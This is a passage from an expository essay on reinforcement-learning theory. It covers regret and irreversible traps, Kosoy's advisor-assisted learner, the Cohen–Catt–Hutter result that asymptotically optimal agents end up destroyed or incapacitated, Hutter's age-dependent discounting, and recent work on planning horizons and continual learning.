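Let p be the probability that the agent presses A first. If A is the good button, the agent's value is at most p, while the best policy gets 1, so the regret is at least 1−p. If B is the good button, the regret is at least p. The two regrets add up to at least 1, so at every γ the regret is at least 1/2 in at least one of the worlds. Therefore no family of policies can learn both worlds, however the policies depend on γ.

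A trap is an irreversible action or event after which the agent can no longer get good long-run reward. Kosoy gives a similar pair of worlds. In the first, one action gives a reward of 1 for as long as the agent keeps taking it, and the other leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever. In the second, the two actions swap roles. She concludes that, without further assumptions about the worlds, no algorithm can have vanishing regret in all of them, even when there are only two.

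Most theoretical guarantees assume either that the world has no traps or that time divides into episodes. In the episodic case, either the world resets after each episode or the agent's regret in an episode is measured taking its earlier behaviour as given. With regret measured this way, an agent that fell into a trap in episode 3 has no regret in episode 4, because nothing it could do in episode 4 would help. Kosoy objects that neither assumption suits an agent that controls an expensive spacecraft or performs surgery.

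Traps don't always prevent learning. Suppose a lamp next to the buttons points to the good one with probability 0.6, independently at each step. After 200 steps, the button it has pointed to most often is the wrong one less than 1% of the time. With an effective horizon of 100,000 steps, an agent that waits this long loses about 0.2% of the value. If the agent waits longer as γ approaches 1, but for a shrinking share of its horizon, its regret tends to 0. Traps prevent learning when the agent has to make an irreversible choice before it can get the relevant information.

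Whether there is a trap also depends on what we count as unknown. Kosoy has pointed out that if a fair coin inside a single world decides which button is good, the trap disappears. No policy could do better than 1/2 on average in that world, so pressing either button has no regret. The agent's prospects are the same as when it assigned a probability of 1/2 to each of two worlds, so an agent that maximises expected value treats the two descriptions alike, even though the regret differs.

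### Learning from an advisor

Kosoy's solution adds an advisor. At each step, the agent can act itself or watch the advisor act instead. She assumes the advisor never enters a trap and takes a Blackwell-optimal action with at least some small probability ε. The agent considers finitely many hypotheses, each describing a finite MDP and the advisor's behaviour in it.

The algorithm divides time into intervals. At the start of each one, the agent draws a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, then follows the best policy for that hypothesis. It discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the action is safe, because the advisor never enters traps. Otherwise the agent lets the advisor act.

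Kosoy proves that, with suitable settings, the agent's regret is at most of order (1−γ)^(1/4) and it calls on the advisor about (1−γ)^(−1/4) times. If we ignore constant factors, an agent with an effective horizon of 100 million steps would call on the advisor about a hundred times and have a regret of at most about 0.01. In the two-button world, it could leave the first press to the advisor.

The bound on regret grows as the number of hypotheses to the power 1.5, so with ten hypotheses it becomes informative only at horizons well over a million steps, unless an unspecified constant in the theorem is small. The interval length and the threshold also depend on γ, so this is a family of policies, one for each γ.

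This approach depends mainly on the assumption about the advisor. Kosoy has conceded that an advisor may only move the difficulty elsewhere. A child can rely on its parents to keep it out of traps, but humanity had no such parent. She has hypothesised that the world happens to be one where a single person or small group can rarely do irreversible damage to everyone, but she didn't find this reassuring about future technology.

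### Doing well from now on

Another way to define success for a learner is to keep the discounting fixed and let time go to infinity. An agent is asymptotically optimal if the value of its remaining future approaches the best value available from its current position. Past mistakes don't count against the agent under this definition. In the two-button world, an agent that presses the wrong button has a regret of 1 at the start for every γ, but it is asymptotically optimal from the next step on because every policy gets 0 from there.

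Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that this kind of success is dangerous to pursue. They consider agents that are asymptotically optimal in every world whose probabilities a computer can calculate, and assume that in the actual world the value of the future never approaches the highest conceivable value. Every event then either happens or becomes inaccessible, with probability 1. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or incapacitated, meaning so restricted that it has no recognisable way to destroy itself.

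An agent that aims to be optimal in every computable world can never stop exploring. However long it has lived, some computable world is consistent with everything it has seen and offers a much higher reward for an untried course of action. To be optimal in that world too, the agent has to keep trying everything, including actions that might destroy it. If each try carries a 1% risk of destruction, the chance of surviving 500 tries is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or less than 1%.

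The theorem covers agents that rule out no computable world in advance, so it may not apply to an agent with narrower expectations. But narrowing them takes prior knowledge, and an agent that has to stay safe needs some source of it. Cohen and colleagues also use a helper. Their agent, Mentee, lets a mentor explore for it, and defers more often when it expects to learn more. In the limit, Mentee performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it defers tends to 0. Matching the mentor is a more modest goal than optimality, because the mentor's own performance may be mediocre.

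### Should the agent just maximise expected utility?

In her 2018 research agenda, Kosoy proposed defining intelligence through guarantees on regret as γ approaches 1. In the discussion that followed, she raised the two-button example as a problem. No learnable class can contain both worlds, so a regret-based theory has to exclude at least one.

A commenter replied that it should exclude neither. The agent should give up asymptotic optimality and maximise expected utility under a fixed prior, which means pressing whichever button it thinks more likely to be good and accepting the risk. In the commenter's view, asymptotic optimality suits limited problems where an agent can safely learn by trial and error, but not steering a civilisation, since nobody should start a nuclear war to test a theory of deterrence.

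Kosoy agreed that one could require only that a policy be close to the Bayesian optimum, but she thought this was the wrong direction for two reasons. The first was computational. Known algorithms come close to the optimum in some learnable classes, but she suspected that doing so was infeasible in general. She later wrote that the general problem is NP-hard, which means no efficient algorithm can solve it exactly unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false.

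Her second reason was that intelligence should work in the actual world, whereas a Bayesian agent only has to do well on average over its prior. If its prior makes it plausible that lifting its left arm leads to hell, it never lifts the arm and never finds out otherwise. The commenter answered that animals have good priors because evolution selects the ones that work from many candidates, but granted that the existence of a simple prior that works well in our world still needs an explanation.

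Kosoy hoped to find a condition under which an agent can learn about each danger before encountering it. The commenter did not object to this research, but warned against believing that an algorithm safe only under such a condition would be safe in our world.

The theorem about Bayesian agents narrows this disagreement. If a countable class of worlds is learnable, maximising expected value under a prior that excludes no world in the class drives regret to 0. If the class is not learnable, the agent can still maximise expected value. For example, if it assigns a probability of 0.6 to A being the good button, it presses A at every γ above 0 and expects a value of 0.6. Expected value is therefore the better aim, because it covers both cases. Regret is useful for checking whether a prior and an algorithm are good. But maximising expected value requires a prior as well as a γ, and neither follows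 from patience.

### Patience that grows with age

A designer might let an agent become more patient as it ages, rather than choosing one γ for life. One way is to raise γ over time, but this makes the agent reverse its own plans.

Suppose an agent can have either a reward of 1 at step 10 or a reward of 3 at step 12. While its discount factor is 0.5, it prefers the 1, because waiting two more steps reduces the 3 to 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. At step 10 its discount factor rises to 0.9. The 3 is now worth 3 × 0.81 = 2.43, so the agent waits for it.

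At step 9, the agent still has γ = 0.5, so it values the reward of 1 at 0.5 and the reward of 3 at 0.375. It would therefore give up a reward of up to 0.125 to remove the option of waiting for the 3, but would regret doing so one step later.

An agent that repeatedly reverses its plans can end up with no reward. In the work-then-collect world, an agent that has worked n steps prefers to work another if its effective horizon is longer than n². If its horizon at age n is 10n, it stops after 10 steps. If its horizon is 2n², it always prefers to work one more step, so it never collects anything, even though at each age it intends to stop later.

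Hutter gives an example in which the horizon doesn't even grow. An agent always looks two steps ahead and receives a single reward of (k−1)/k if it first acts at step k. At every step, acting one step later looks slightly better than acting now, so the agent postpones acting forever.

### Fixed weights for each date

The agent avoids reversals if each date has a fixed weight that doesn't depend on when the agent looks at it. Hutter's main example gives step t the weight

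1/(t(t+1)),

so the first weights are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and 1/20. Steps 10 and 12 have weights of 1/110 and 1/156. A 3 at step 12 therefore always beats a 1 at step 10, at whatever age the agent makes the comparison.

The weights from step k onwards add up to 1/k, and those from step 2k onwards add up to half of that. An agent at step k therefore places half of its remaining weight on the next k steps, so its horizon equals its age. Hutter finds this appealing because nobody has to choose a time scale in advance, and because people seldom plan further ahead than they have already lived.

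A growing horizon also helps the agent learn. Given a choice between the sure option that pays 0.6 and option B, which has a 10% chance of being good, an agent with γ = 0.9 never tries B. An agent with the weights 1/(t(t+1)) plans from the start to try B at step 25 or 26, which are equally good. Hutter cites his earlier result that in worlds where every mistake is reversible, agents with these weights eventually do as well as if they had known the world all along.

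The drawback is the beginning. Half of all the weight falls on the first step, so the agent prefers a reward of 1 at step 1 and nothing afterwards to a reward of 0.99 at every step from step 2 onwards. It is close to myopic exactly when it knows least and might walk into a trap. In the work-then-collect world, working n steps is worth

(1 − 1/n)/(n+1),

which is highest, at 1/6, for n = 2 and n = 3. The agent therefore settles for an average reward of 1/2 or 2/3, although it could get as close to 1 as it liked.

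A designer can reduce the weight on the first steps by treating the agent as already old at the start. If it begins with the weights of a 999-step-old agent, the first step gets only a thousandth of the total. But the designer then has to choose the starting age, just as they would otherwise have to choose γ. Any fixed weights with a finite sum put nearly all of their total on some finite stretch of time, so no such weighting is perfectly patient.

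### When growing horizons agree with the average

Hutter compares the long-run average with the discounted value of the remaining future as the agent ages. He divides this value by the sum of the remaining weights, so that a constant reward of 1 is always worth 1. The weights may take almost any form, provided they have a finite sum and never increase. He proves three results:

- If the horizon grows at least in proportion to age, then whenever the long-run average exists, the value of the remaining future tends to it.
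- If the horizon grows at most in proportion to age, then whenever the value of the remaining future has a limit, the long-run average exists and equals it.
- If both limits exist, they are equal, however the horizon grows.

With the weights 1/(t(t+1)), the horizon grows exactly in proportion to the agent's age, so each limit exists if and only if the other does. With the weights 1/(t ln² t), which start at step 2, the horizon grows roughly as the square of the age. The table shows how an agent values its remaining future as it ages under three sets of weights.

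| Reward sequence | Long-run average | Fixed γ = 0.9 | 1/(t(t+1)) | 1/(t ln² t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) | 1/2 | alternates between 0.526 and 0.474 | tends to 1/2 | tends to 1/2 |
| one 1, one 0, two 1s, two 0s, three 1s, ... | 1/2 | swings between 0 and 1 | tends to 1/2 | tends to 1/2 |
| blocks of 1s and 0s that double in length | none | swings between 0 and 1 | swings between 1/3 and 2/3 | tends to 1/2 |

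The limiting value depends on how many blocks fit inside the horizon. If the running average converges, each block must be short compared with the time before it. A horizon proportional to age then covers many blocks, and their effects even out. A fixed horizon covers only part of one block once the blocks are long enough. In the last row, each block is about as long as the agent's whole past, so only a horizon that grows faster than age can cover many of them. An agent with such a horizon assigns the sequence a limiting value of 1/2, although the sequence has no long-run average.

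These theorems describe how an agent late in its life values the rewards that remain. They don't imply that an agent with such weights chooses the plan with the highest average, because it makes its early choices with a short horizon. For example, the agent that works for only two or three steps satisfies all of these theorems.

### When data are scarce

An agent that learns from little data may do better planning with a lower γ than its designer's goals suggest. Lefebvre and Durand study an agent that estimates a model of its world from data and then plans with that model in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (2025). They evaluate the resulting policy with a γ high enough for Blackwell optimality, and ask what γ the agent should use for planning.

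The loss can be split into two parts. The bias is what the agent would lose by planning with a lower γ even if it knew the world exactly. The variance is the additional loss from planning with an inaccurate model. With unlimited data the variance disappears, and a high γ is best. With little data, a high γ makes the agent rely on its model's predictions far into the future, where small errors have large effects.

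Suppose an agent can take a reward of 1 now, or start a machine that gives a reward of 0.01 per step and has a 5% chance of breaking down after each step. The machine lasts 20 steps on average and yields 0.2 in total, so the reward of 1 is better at every γ. But the agent has watched the machine for only ten steps. There is a 60% chance it has seen no breakdown, in which case it might naively estimate that the machine lasts forever. With that estimate, the agent values the machine at 10 if γ = 0.999, and starts it. If γ = 0.9, it values the machine at 0.1 and correctly takes the 1.

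Lefebvre and Durand derive upper bounds on both parts of the loss. The bounds are small if the agent's actions have little influence on the next state, or if all states are about equally valuable. For example, a shop whose recommendations today don't affect which customers come tomorrow can plan with γ = 0. They also show that when an agent sees its state imperfectly, its actions appear to influence its next observation no more than they influence the true state. They take this as a reason to plan less far ahead when observations are poor.

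The evidence is suggestive at best. An upper bound on the loss doesn't show that a lower γ does better, and calculating the bound requires the true model, which the agent lacks. Still, the γ that defines what the designer wants can differ from the γ the agent uses for planning, so the success of a low γ in planning is no evidence that the designer should care less about the future.

### Agents that never stop learning

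All of these measures except asymptotic optimality compare the agent with the best policy from the start. Bowling and Elelimy (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this comparison makes little sense for an agent in a world far more complex than itself. Such an agent never returns to an earlier situation, so nobody can rerun its life to estimate an expected total. It also never finds a final policy after which it could stop learning.

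Bowling and Elelimy propose judging the agent by the situations it actually encounters. At each step, we compare its expected discounted reward over the next H steps with what it would have expected had it changed its policy in some systematic way, such as by following one fixed policy. The agent's deviation regret is the average of these differences over its life so far. If this average tends to 0 for every change in a chosen set, they call the agent hindsight rational. The measure can be used without assuming that the world is finite or that the agent's mistakes are reversible.

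As with asymptotic optimality, an agent can meet this objective even if it falls into a trap. An agent that presses the wrong button has a large regret at that step, because always pressing the other button would have been much better. From then on every policy gets 0 reward, so the agent's regret is 0 at every later step and its average regret tends to 0.

Bowling and Elelimy acknowledge that deviation regret can't rank agents, because agents that act differently end up in different situations. An agent stuck in a trap has no regret, while one that earns 0.9 per step and could earn 0.95 has some. They recommend the measure for judging how well an agent adapts to its circumstances, and accept that comparisons between agents may still have to use expected discounted reward. The measure also needs a discount factor or a fixed H, so someone has to decide how far ahead the agent should look.
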